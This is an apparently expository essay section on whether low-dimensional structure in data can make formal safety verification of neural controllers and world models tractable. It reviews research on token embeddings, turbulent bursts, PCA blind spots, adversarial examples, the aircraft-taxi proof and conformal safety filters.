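Some data may not fit any smooth manifold. A language model first converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its embedding. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether these vectors could lie on a manifold without sharp bends.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen token. As with the correlation dimension, the slope of the count against distance on logarithmic scales gives the dimension. On a manifold, this slope should stay the same at all distances below the reach. If it changes significantly within that range, the neighbourhood isn't part of a manifold with that reach.

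| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test | Median dimension at small distances | Median dimension at larger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but passing doesn't show that a token's neighbourhood is a manifold. The estimated dimension also varies greatly from token to token. In Mistral7B, the middle half of the small-distance estimates ranges from 9 to 220. Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four sets of embeddings is a single manifold.

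A smooth but very sharply curved manifold could also fail the test, because the researchers had to estimate the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. That explanation would be little better for a verifier, since a set with such a small reach needs very fine cells before its low dimension helps. The embeddings pose the same problem as the thin tube. They look simple at large distances, but at small distances the median dimension for Llemma7B equals the full 4,096 coordinates.

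These results are about the inputs to language models and don't show that the latent states of a robot's world model behave the same way. A verifier could list a model's tokens one by one instead of covering the space around them, but Mistral7B has about 10^45 possible sequences of ten tokens, so the verifier would have to group similar sequences. Grouping works only if nearby tokens have similar effects, and that assumption is hardest to justify around the tokens that fail the test.

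## Do dangerous states lie off the typical manifold?

Some do, but the objection combines four different cases, and low dimension helps with some more than others. The cart in its corridor illustrates all four. First, a danger may lie on a stretch of the centre line that the cart visits only once a year, which makes it rare but still on the manifold. Second, gusts may push the cart 1.875 metres sideways into the pillar, a short way off the manifold. Third, a door that stayed shut throughout the recording may lead to a second corridor, a separate region with no data. Fourth, the environment may change. If fresh floor wax means each correction removes only a tenth of the cart's offset instead of half, the limit on that offset rises from 2 metres to 10, well beyond the walls.

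| Where the danger lies | Does low dimension help? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the manifold, but rarely visited | Yes | The whole manifold, including parts with few data |
| Slightly off the manifold | Sometimes | A bound on the departure, and either few directions for it or cells wider than it |
| In a separate region never sampled | Only once someone has found the region | A way to search beyond the data |
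| In a changed environment | No | New assumptions and a new proof |

A changed environment is not really an objection to low dimension, because a proof covering all 11,000 cells of the corridor would fail the same way if it assumed the old floor. The other three cases depend on where a system's dangerous states lie, which researchers have studied closely in turbulence.

### Bursts in Kolmogorov flow

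In Kolmogorov flow, the standard test case for turbulence, a steady force pushes alternate bands of a sheet of fluid in opposite directions. The sheet fills a square whose opposite edges join up. The Reynolds number, Re, rises as the fluid becomes less viscous. Viscosity turns kinetic energy into heat at a rate called the dissipation. At Re = 40 the dissipation is usually low but occasionally jumps in a burst. These bursts can stand in for the dangerous events that verification is meant to rule out.

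Cleary and Page (2025), in *Estimating the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor dimension*, trained autoencoders on 400,000 snapshots of the flow at each of nine Reynolds numbers (Re) from 25 to 400. The latent vector had 1,024 numbers, but the network's design and training pushed it to use as few independent directions as possible. Cleary and Page counted those directions and added 17 for the flow's symmetries, 16 of them for mirrored and shifted copies of each state. Adding those 16 errs on the high side, since extra copies of a set don't raise its dimension, and they present the total as an upper bound. Above Re = 40, the total grew roughly as Re^(1/3), so a tenfold increase in Re about doubles it.

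The proven bounds on the dimension of the flow's global attractor grow roughly as Re^(4/3), so a tenfold increase in Re raises them more than twentyfold. This is compatible with Cleary and Page's Re^(1/3) estimate, which covers only the part of the attractor that long turbulent runs visit. The lower bound on the whole attractor counts the independent directions in which tiny disturbances can grow and carry the flow away from its smooth, steady state. A long turbulent run may never come near that state. But if the flow could start near it, a sound proof would have to cover all those directions, and the Re^(1/3) estimate would be far too low.

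When Cleary and Page trained networks on unfiltered snapshots, the networks reconstructed quiet flow well and bursts poorly. Bursts have more complex patterns and are too rare to add much to the average error that training minimises. Cleary and Page then kept every snapshot above a chosen dissipation and discarded most of the rest, which left about 60,000 at Re = 40. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary snapshots, this greatly reduced the error on bursts and slightly reduced the error on quiet flow. The final networks had an average error of about 0.5% at Re = 40 and 3.5% at Re = 400, and bursts remained somewhat harder to reconstruct.

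These bursts belong to the first case, because the flow reaches them without outside disturbance and the same kind of network could represent them once they made up more of the training data. Low dimension helps here, but the remedy worked only because the record already contained bursts and the researchers knew to look at dissipation.

The flow also has states that seem to be missing from a turbulent record. Cleary and Page examined 252 periodic orbits at Re = 100, which are exact solutions that repeat forever unless the flow is disturbed. The vast majority look like ordinary turbulence when judged by how much energy enters and leaves the flow, but almost all of them lie apart from it in the network's latent coordinates. Some of this separation could come from how the network encodes states unlike its training data, but earlier work also found that many of these orbits move away from the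 turbulent states as Re increases. If the orbits really are separate, they are examples of the third case, because they obey the same equations but are absent even from a very long record.

### Choosing coordinates by variance or by effect

Even when the data include rare states, a verifier can lose the information that distinguishes them, depending on which coordinates it keeps. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing coordinates for Kolmogorov flow at Re = 40. Each snapshot had 65,536 numbers, one per point on a 256 by 256 grid.

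The first way was principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance alone. The second, CoBRAS, also considers how strongly each direction affects a quantity that the user chooses. Zolman and colleagues chose the dissipation over the next four time units. For each snapshot, they calculated how a small change in each of the 65,536 numbers would alter that dissipation. Changing the numbers one at a time would take 65,536 extra simulations per snapshot, but backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients when training neural networks, computes all these effects in one backward pass through the simulator.

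Let the columns of a matrix X be the snapshots and the columns of Y be these gradients, both suitably scaled. CoBRAS finds the singular value decomposition

YᵀX = UΣVᵀ

and keeps the r largest singular values in Σ. It then forms two sets of patterns, Ψ = YUΣ^(−1/2) and Φ = XVΣ^(−1/2), using only the matching columns of U and V. The patterns in Ψ turn a snapshot x into a short list of coordinates, z = Ψᵀx, and those in Φ turn the coordinates back into an approximate snapshot, Φz. Roughly speaking, a direction ranks high if the flow varies a lot along it and the future dissipation responds strongly to it.

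For example, suppose a system has two independent variables, a with a standard deviation of 10 and b with a standard deviation of 0.1, and future harm equals 1,000b. If each method can keep only one coordinate, principal component analysis keeps a, which has 99.99% of the variance but no effect on harm, while CoBRAS keeps b.

Zolman and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a burst would occur within a given time. A classifier using two CoBRAS coordinates caught a high share of bursts up to about 8 time units ahead, and the share levelled off at about half beyond 16. Classifiers using principal component analysis needed at least eight coordinates to do as well. The classifier with two CoBRAS coordinates also caught more bursts than one that used all 65,536 numbers.

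Both coordinates describe one large wave that spans the square. On a plot of the two, quiet states form a ring whose radius is the strength of the wave. Before a burst, the wave weakens and the state moves into the middle of the ring. The first two principal components pick out almost the same wave, so the warning in this flow lay in directions of high variance. But measuring the wave with principal components mixes bursts with quiet states.

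The advantage of CoBRAS narrowed above Re = 60. Cleary and Page likewise found that bursts formed distinct clusters in a map of the latent coordinates at Re = 40, but were spread fairly evenly through it at Re = 400. Bursts may therefore be distinct from other states only when turbulence is weak.

### A warning in the low-variance variables

Low variance was a bigger problem in the second system that Zolman and colleagues studied, a network of 101 coupled oscillators. Each oscillator follows the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, which describes cells that fire and then recover, such as neurons. The variable x represents an oscillator's activity, and y represents its recovery. Usually only some of the oscillators fire together, and the network's average energy peaks at about 0.06, but occasionally they all do, and the average energy reaches about 0.3.

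The y variables are about a tenth the size of the x variables, so they have only about a hundredth of the variance, and principal component analysis gives them almost no weight. CoBRAS, with average energy as its chosen quantity, gave them much more weight and singled out oscillator 23. When its x and y have the same sign, the activity tends to spread until the whole network fires. When they have opposite signs, the oscillators fall out of step and the network calms down. A verifier that dropped the y variables could detect that oscillator 23 was active, but not whether the network was about to fire or calm down.

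Earlier researchers found that the chance of a full burst rises sharply once 23 oscillators are active, which supports the result. With two CoBRAS coordinates, a classifier predicting bursts 50 time units ahead correctly identified 96% of the calm states and 87% of the states that led to a burst.

### The Risk Shadow

Principal component analysis can discard all the information that predicts a failure. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) proves that this happens if the failure depends only on the discarded coordinates and these are independent of the ones kept. Even the best classifier using the kept coordinates then does no better than one that always gives the same answer. Tembine reports that this can happen even when the kept coordinates account for more than 99.9999% of the variance.

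Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 1. The first accounts for just over 99.9999% of the variance. If both follow a bell curve and the system fails whenever the second exceeds 3, it fails about once in 740 draws, and the first coordinate doesn't help predict when. A classifier that never predicts a failure would still be right more than 99.8% of the time.

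The theorem is correct but assumes the worst case, and one of Tembine's examples doesn't fit it. In that example, 98% of the states have a first coordinate of 10 or −10 and a second coordinate of 0. The other 2% are failures, with a first coordinate of 0 and a second coordinate of 1. Principal component analysis keeps only the first coordinate, which has 99.98% of the variance. The failures can still be detected, because a rule that flags every state with a first coordinate between −5 and 5 would catch them all. Tembine concludes that they are undetectable because no single cutoff separates them from the other states.

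In real data the loss is usually partial. One of Tembine's datasets has 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. After principal component analysis, a classifier gave a fraudulent payment a higher risk score than a legitimate one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Tembine chose the coordinates to minimise the cost of wrong decisions, the figure rose to 91%, but that method needs examples of fraud to learn from and a cost for each kind of mistake.

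The result therefore shows that a high share of explained variance is no evidence against rare failures in low-variance directions. It doesn't show that rare failures usually occur there. The same caution applies to the dimension estimates, because local principal component analysis ignores directions whose variance falls below a cutoff.

### Adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers offers evidence about small departures from the manifold. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) summarises several earlier arguments that such images lie off the manifold of natural images. One of these, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), is geometric and stresses how many directions lead off the manifold.

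Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, stretching, slanting and rotating them, then altered the 784 pixels of each image until a network misread it. For each altered image, they searched the manifold for the nearest image of the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original, so the alteration had moved the image off the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same for handwritten characters, whose manifold they could only approximate.

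Geometry explains much of this result. A random direction in 784 dimensions has, on average, about 1.3% of its squared length along a ten-dimensional manifold, so nearly any change to the pixels points almost straight off it. Finding that attacks on pixels lead off the manifold therefore doesn't show that the network is reliable on it.

Stutz and colleagues found that a classifier can fail on images that lie on the manifold. They trained generative networks that produce each kind of character from ten latent numbers, then altered those numbers instead of the pixels. This produced images that the classifier got wrong even though they still looked like the original character, perhaps with a bolder stroke or a missing tail. These errors were much harder to find than standard adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary failures to generalise, partly because training on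 such images made the classifier more accurate on new images.

Later work gives errors on the manifold a larger role. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks along an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it. This counts against the idea that networks fail only on inputs that lie off the manifold, although some of the attacked images may lie slightly off the true manifold, because the one used was approximate. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), which used images of curves, the images on which attacks succeeded tended to be harder than usual even before the attack. When the network had trained on noisy images, the errors caused by attacks looked much like its ordinary mistakes.

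A verifier that uses cells needs far more of them to search for errors off the manifold than for errors on it. On the manifold, it could divide each of the ten latent numbers into ten bins, which gives 10^10 cells for each kind of character. Off the manifold, every pixel can vary, so even splitting each pixel's allowed range in two gives 2^784, or about 10^236, cells around a single image. The low dimension of natural images doesn't reduce that number, because an image can leave the manifold in any of hundreds of directions.

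The second premise of the case against state explosion, that a network learns the low-dimensional set on which its data lie, also has a problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". This set has a very high dimension, and many of the inputs in it look like pure noise to a person. They argue that the set fills so much of the input space that every image is close to some input the network would call a cat. A network can therefore learn to recognise cats without learning where the set of cat pictures ends. A verifier can't assume that a network that steers a vehicle will respond sensibly to a camera image slightly unlike its training data.

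### Is danger itself low-dimensional?

Defenders of the low-dimensional approach can reply that rare states may occupy many dimensions, as long as only a few affect the harm. The results of Zolman and colleagues support this. Two coordinates out of 65,536 gave useful warning of bursts in the flow, as did two out of 202 in the oscillator network. In a model of rogue waves at sea, a classifier using CoBRAS coordinates predicted about 93% of the waves.

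The researchers also built controllers that acted only through these coordinates. In test runs of all three systems, the controllers prevented the extreme events completely. The control in Kolmogorov flow was weak, with a squared magnitude at most about 0.5% of the flow's. Preventing the events this way is stronger evidence than predicting them well, because a coordinate can predict an event without influencing it. If a verifier needed fine cells in only two such coordinates, ten bins per axis would give 100 cells.

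The reply works only for a harm that someone has named in advance. CoBRAS can handle several quantities at once, but each may need its own directions. If ten kinds of accident each depended on two coordinates of its own, the verifier would again have to handle 20 dimensions. The leading patterns can also change with the time horizon. When Zolman and colleagues looked one time unit ahead, the leading pattern was a wave aligned with the driving force. At eight time units, that wave didn't clearly appear among the first six patterns, although four coordinates predicted bursts about equally well in both cases.

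A single harm can also have several causes. *Mechanisms and pathways of extreme events in partially observed stochastic dynamical systems* (Moser, Chen and Andreou, 2026) studies systems in which hidden variables trigger extremes in the observed ones. In one model, some extremes came from a change in the damping, some from a change in the forcing, and some from both. Coordinates that warn of extremes with one cause may miss those with another. If the variable that starts an event isn't recorded, combining the recorded variables may not recover the warning. Moser and colleagues could reconstruct the hidden variables more fully by using observations from after the event, which a warning system doesn't have.

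In the cart example, what the gradients reveal depends on which quantity the verifier chooses. Suppose the verifier has only the record from still air and wants to rule out hitting the pillar. If it chooses the distance to the pillar, the gradient at a point on the centre line shows that moving sideways would change that distance. A method that used only gradients could therefore discover the sideways offset, even though the offset never varied in the data. CoBRAS couldn't give the offset its own coordinate, because it also requires variation in the data and the recorded cart moved only along the loop. If the verifier chose the force of contact with the pillar instead, the gradient would be zero at every recorded point, and neither method would find anything.

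Kolmogorov flow was a much easier case, because the record already contained bursts and the simulator could supply gradients as the flow approached them. Zolman and colleagues also tried replacing the simulator with a neural network trained on the snapshots, and its gradients gave almost the same first two patterns. This is promising for systems that lack such a simulator. But a network trained only on the cart's movements in still air would have no data on the effect of gusts.

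Coordinates that are good enough for prediction may also be too coarse for a proof. The classifier for the oscillator network missed about one in eight of the states that led to a burst. States with the same two coordinates can have different futures, and a sound abstraction has to include all of those futures. The verifier would therefore need to bound every effect the discarded coordinates could have.

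For regions that ordinary operation never visits, a better approach is to choose new samples deliberately. *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (Blanchard and Sapsis, 2020) describes a method that fits a statistical model to a few runs of a system, then uses the model to choose each new run, favouring inputs likely to produce unusual results. The method also identifies inputs that have little effect on the result and uses fewer runs to explore them. Blanchard and Sapsis used it to estimate the probability of rare events and to find their precursors in problems with up to 30 dimensions.

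This could expose a danger missing from years of normal records, but it isn't guaranteed to, because early runs may make a dangerous region look harmless. Blanchard and Sapsis's method also assumes that the user can run the system from any point in a range of inputs fixed beforehand. With a simulator, the user could test gusts that the cart has never met, but could find the second corridor only if someone had included it in the simulation.

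## What can be proved from a low-dimensional set learned from data?

A record of a system's past operation is enough to calculate how much the record might have missed. Suppose each of N observations independently has a probability p of falling in some dangerous region. The chance that they all miss the region is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small, which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. If no observation falls in the region, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, but we can't rule out a value just under that.

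Cleary and Page used 400,000 snapshots at each Reynolds number, for which the limit is 7.5 × 10^(−6). A region with a probability of 10^(−7) would be missing from about 96% of records of that size, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30 million observations. Yet a robot that makes ten decisions a second would be in that region once every twelve days on average, and a fleet of a thousand such robots once every 17 minutes.

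This calculation doesn't depend on dimension. If the 400,000 observations lie on a three-dimensional surface, a verifier needs fewer cells to cover that surface, but the upper limit on how much the record could have missed is still 3/N.

Real records usually justify less than this. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so a million frames may be worth only a few thousand independent observations. The calculation also requires choosing the region before looking at the data. Finding that states lie close to a manifold fitted to them reveals little about new states. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding back part of the data. Suppose they fit a tube to half of the 400,000 observations and the other 200,000 all fall inside it. If future operation resembles the past, they can be 95% confident that the probability of a state outside the tube is below 1.5 × 10^(−5), but a sound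 proof must still account for such states.

### Recovering a manifold from samples

In 2008, Partha Niyogi, Stephen Smale and Shmuel Weinberger proved that one can recover a manifold's overall shape from a finite random sample if its curvature is limited and the samples come evenly from all of it. Their method puts a ball of radius ε around every sample, where ε is less than half the manifold's reach. With enough samples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every point of the manifold is within ε/2 of a sample and that the balls together have the same number of pieces and holes as the manifold. Cells built around the samples would then cover the whole manifold.

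For a manifold of dimension d and volume V, the number of samples needed is about

N = (V / v(ε/4)) · ln(V / (δ·v(ε/8))),

where v(r) is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r. The first factor is roughly the number of small patches in the manifold, and the logarithm allows for the extra samples needed to hit every patch at least once. If the cart's 100-metre centre line is a circle, ε is 1 metre and δ is 0.05, about 1,800 samples are enough. For an eight-dimensional sphere of volume 1, with ε at 0.1, it takes about 6 × 10^13. The amount of data therefore grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, just as the number of cells does.

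The proof depends most on the assumption of even sampling, which gives every patch of a given size a known minimum probability. Uneven sampling would also suffice if some such minimum were known. However, the data can't supply one, because a region with no samples might have a probability of zero or of almost 3/N. The cart's record from still air, for instance, has no samples from the band beside the centre line. The minimum has to come from knowing how the data were collected, for example by placing a vehicle at random positions.

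### The aircraft-taxi proof

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did choose positions at random, and their paper, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, gives the clearest example of a proof over a learned low-dimensional set. They studied a simulated Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, which software crops, converts to greyscale and shrinks to 8 by 16 pixels. A neural network estimates the two state variables from these 128 pixel values, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

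A grid over the space of 128-pixel images would have too many cells to be feasible, and it would also be hard to define which cells contain pictures of a runway.

Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that produces pictures realistic enough to fool a second network trained to spot fakes. The generator takes four numbers: the two state variables and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between pictures taken at the same offset and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They then connected the generator to the controller, forming a single network that maps the four numbers to the estimates that set the steering angle.

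The proof has four steps.

1. Divide each state variable into 128 bins, which gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that the network can produce from any state in the cell and any allowed values of the latent variables. The algorithm splits the four-dimensional input into smaller and smaller boxes until its answer is accurate to 0.0001.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate the range of states the aircraft could reach next, and add a transition to every cell that this range touches.
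4. Search the resulting abstraction for paths that leave the runway.

The latent variables make the second step more work, but they don't add cells to the abstraction. They can take new values at every time step, so the proof covers every possible sequence of generated pictures.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If the error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for the remaining starting states on the runway, in which the aircraft is near the edge and points away from the centre.

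This is a success for the case against state explosion, since the proof needed cells for two dimensions instead of 128. But the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can make, and the generator learned from 10,000 simulated pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues sampled the offset and heading evenly, so the data cover those two variables well, but other kinds of variation much less well. Even on that stretch, a feature present in 0.03% of pictures could be missing from all 10,000. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

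The proof doesn't cover everything the generator can make. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1, but found in their first verification results that values near the edge often produced pictures with artefacts. They therefore limited the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the square of latent values. This is reasonable if the removed pictures look nothing like a runway, but it means they adjusted the set covered by the proof after seeing which values caused problems in verification.

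Katz and colleagues used a measure called recall to check how well the generator represents real inputs. For each training picture, they calculated the distance to the closest picture the generator can make for the same state. Recall is the share of training pictures for which this distance is within a chosen limit. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. Recall helped them reject another generator, which could produce only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line.

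However, recall can't fill the gap in the proof, because it is measured on the same pictures that trained the generator and so can't detect a kind of picture missing from them. The controller could also respond differently to a training picture than to a generated picture close to it. Earlier researchers had shown that this risk is real by finding sequences of pixel noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway.

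### Later versions of the taxi proof

The original proof assumes the controller updates the steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, tried faster updates, which normally improve control. With the same number of cells, the share they could verify fell from 90% at one update per second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred.

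Errors build up because the abstraction rounds every step outwards to whole cells. Each cell is about 17 centimetres wide. At a hundred updates per second, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off course drifts less than a centimetre sideways in one step. But if the range of possible next states overlaps a neighbouring cell, the abstraction treats all of that cell as reachable, so the modelled aircraft can cross a whole cell at every step. Low dimension doesn't prevent this error, and making the cells small enough to track these movements would greatly increase the number of cells.

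ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the network near each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error, then following the aircraft's motion continuously. They labelled 84% of cells safe, but that figure isn't yet proved, because two existing tools for checking the margins were inconclusive for about 80% of cells and found the margin too small in a few. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the safe share to 83%, and the checks had much the same results. Cai, Fan and Bak reduced the accumulated error by analysing several control steps as one large network. Both methods make the analysis more precise but still rely on a generator to stand in for the camera.

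Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, address the gap between real and generated pictures by assuming that, for every state and visual environment, the real picture is within a distance ε of one the generator can make. Their proof covers all pictures within ε of a generated one, which form a tube around the set of generated pictures. A verification tool calculates bounds on the controller's output over parts of this tube, so they don't have to divide the extra pixel directions into cells.

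If the assumption is true, this is a large improvement on the original proof because it also covers real pictures. But no finite collection of pictures can establish a claim about every visual environment, and Ma and colleagues report no value of ε for their experiments. They say that in practice the assumption depends on enough training data and a flexible enough generator.

The new generator has ten latent variables instead of two. To keep the work manageable, Ma and colleagues check every latent value but only a random sample of starting states. If V of N sampled starts pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of all starts that are safe is at least

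V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

They used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence, the square root in the formula is about 0.03, so even if every sampled start passes, the formula guarantees safety for only about 97% of starts. In that case, the 3/N rule guarantees 99.85%. Both guarantees cover a fixed number of steps and assume that future starts come from the same distribution as the sample.

Ma and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a real car at one-tenth scale. They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, which gave much stronger guarantees than three other training methods. For the real car, they adapted the simulated car's generator using only 400 photographs. By the 3/N rule, those photographs could have missed something visible in 0.75% of the car's views. The pictures were only 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, and Ma and colleagues list higher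 resolutions and more latent variables as unsolved problems.

### Learned discrete abstractions

The taxi proof uses known equations of motion and a uniform grid. Another approach is to learn the cells and the transitions between them from data. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) did this with a variational autoencoder. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced it with a Wasserstein autoencoder, which trains up to ten times faster.

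Both methods apply to Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. An encoder turns each state into a short string of bits, and each possible string is one cell. Each method reserves some bits for labels such as "unsafe", so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a cell. A second network learns the probabilities of moving between cells. Each method also trains a simpler version of the agent's policy that depends only on the current cell. A model checker then calculates how likely this policy is to fail in the learned model.

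The number of cells can be very small. Delgrange and colleagues used 512 cells for CartPole, a task with four state variables in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They used 16,384 for LunarLander, which has eight state variables, whereas ten bins per axis would have given 100 million cells. The simplified policies generally performed as well as the originals in the real environments.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this performance suggests. It depends on two measures of error. L_P is the average difference between the learned model's predictions of the next cell and what happens in the real environment, and L_R is the average error in the predicted reward. Both averages use the states the simplified policy usually visits. Then the average difference in behaviour between a real state and its cell is at most

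(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ),

where γ is a discount that gives less weight to later events. With γ at 0.99, the formula multiplies the errors by about 100. For CartPole, the reported values are 0.005 for L_R and 0.40 for L_P, which give a limit of about 40. The difference between two failure probabilities can't exceed 1, so this limit is useless. The same is true of the other four tasks, where the formula gives between 15 and 68. The model checker's answer for CartPole, a discounted failure probability of 3.2%, may well be accurate, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

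Better training could reduce these errors, but L_P would still hide rare mistakes because, like the average distance to a fitted manifold, it is an average. The learned model could predict a safe recovery for every crash of the real system in some rarely visited region, with almost no effect on L_P.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a limit for any two states that share a cell. This limit is the formula above multiplied by the sum of 1/p for the two states, where p is how often the policy visits each one. If the policy visits one of them once in a million steps, the limit is at least a million times larger than that formula. The guarantee can therefore be useful for frequently visited states but is practically useless for the rare states that cause accidents.

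### Reachability in a learned latent space

Researchers often have no usable equations of motion for robots that handle soft or loose objects, so they have turned to world models. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter that lets another controller act freely until its next action looks dangerous, then takes over. The filter has to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable, such as when a robot has pulled up a bag so quickly that the contents will spill whatever the robot does next.

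The method begins with a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when state s is a failure. It then looks for a value V(s) that satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the worst margin the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means that the robot can't avoid failing.

A computer can solve this equation on a grid for three state variables, but one of the world models had 544 latent numbers, far too many for a grid. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to approximate V. They also learned f and ℓ from data, using a world model for f and a classifier trained on labelled images for ℓ.

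One test used a simulated car with three state variables, so that the learned filter could be compared with an exact solution. The filter wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 difficult starts where the exact controller could avoid the obstacle, the learned controller avoided it in 240. A version that used the car's true state instead of images avoided it in 246. The images contained many more numbers than the car's three variables, but using them made little difference to the result. This gives some support to the case against state explosion, although ten crashes in 250 avoidable situations would be far too many for a real vehicle.

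The filter also helped a real robot lift an open bag of sweets. With a poorly trained controller, the robot spilled some in 11 of 15 runs, and the filter reduced this to 4. It still worked with bags of different colours but failed to prevent spills with two of three types of chocolate sweet in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gave the new bags latent states similar to the old ones, although the bags moved differently. If so, checking that a latent state is close to the learned set wouldn't have revealed the problem.

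Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution for V would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their approximate solution has no formal guarantee.

### Filters that avoid unfamiliar predictions

A world model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model was used to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would be somewhere safe instead. The predicted latent state resembled those from training, so a test of whether it lay near the learned set would have passed it.

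Seo and colleagues therefore test the current latent state and action together. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, excluding differences caused by randomness in the system itself. The networks should agree where training data were plentiful and are more likely to differ where data were scarce. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the filter treats the step as a failure and steers away from it.

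They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Suppose there are 999 held-out scores, and the next score should exceed the limit at most 1% of the time. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they were collected carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all sorted. The 990th smallest held-out score is therefore a suitable limit. The method requires exchangeability but no assumptions about the dimension or shape of the data.

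Seo and colleagues apply the method to whole trajectories because successive steps depend on each other. All the held-out trajectories are familiar, since nobody can collect a representative sample of situations that haven't come up. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, not how often it misses an unfamiliar danger.

In the paper's simulated car experiment, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states in a dangerous area that never appeared in the training data. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. The higher threshold still meets the guarantee, because it causes even fewer false alarms.

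The filter still helped in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the new filter. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances appear, and they warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. Their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar predictions, but not the robot's safety.

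*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify what the robot should avoid by giving it an image. It uses conformal prediction to set how similar a state must be to that image to count as a failure. The conformal guarantee covers the similarity score, but the filter applies the same threshold to its learned approximation of V, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors are small.

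### Planning with calibrated prediction errors

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) came closer to a guarantee for the whole system. Their method plans a path through the latent space of a world model, then computes a tube around the path and feedback that corrects the robot when it drifts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They use conformal prediction to bound the world model's error at each step. The error exceeds this bound with probability at most δ/T at each step, so the probability that it does so at any of the T steps is at most δ.

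The limit at each step is an ellipsoid instead of a set of cells. Describing the shape of an ellipsoid in n dimensions takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or about 148,000 for n = 544. Using an ellipsoid therefore avoids exponential growth even without low intrinsic dimension, though it can fit a curved set poorly.

The method still needs a lot of data to rule out rare errors. For a plan of T steps and an allowed failure probability δ, conformal prediction gives a finite bound only if there are at least T/δ − 1 held-out transitions. A ten-step plan needs 199 transitions for a 5% chance of failure and about ten million for a one-in-a-million chance, which is broadly consistent with the coverage argument.

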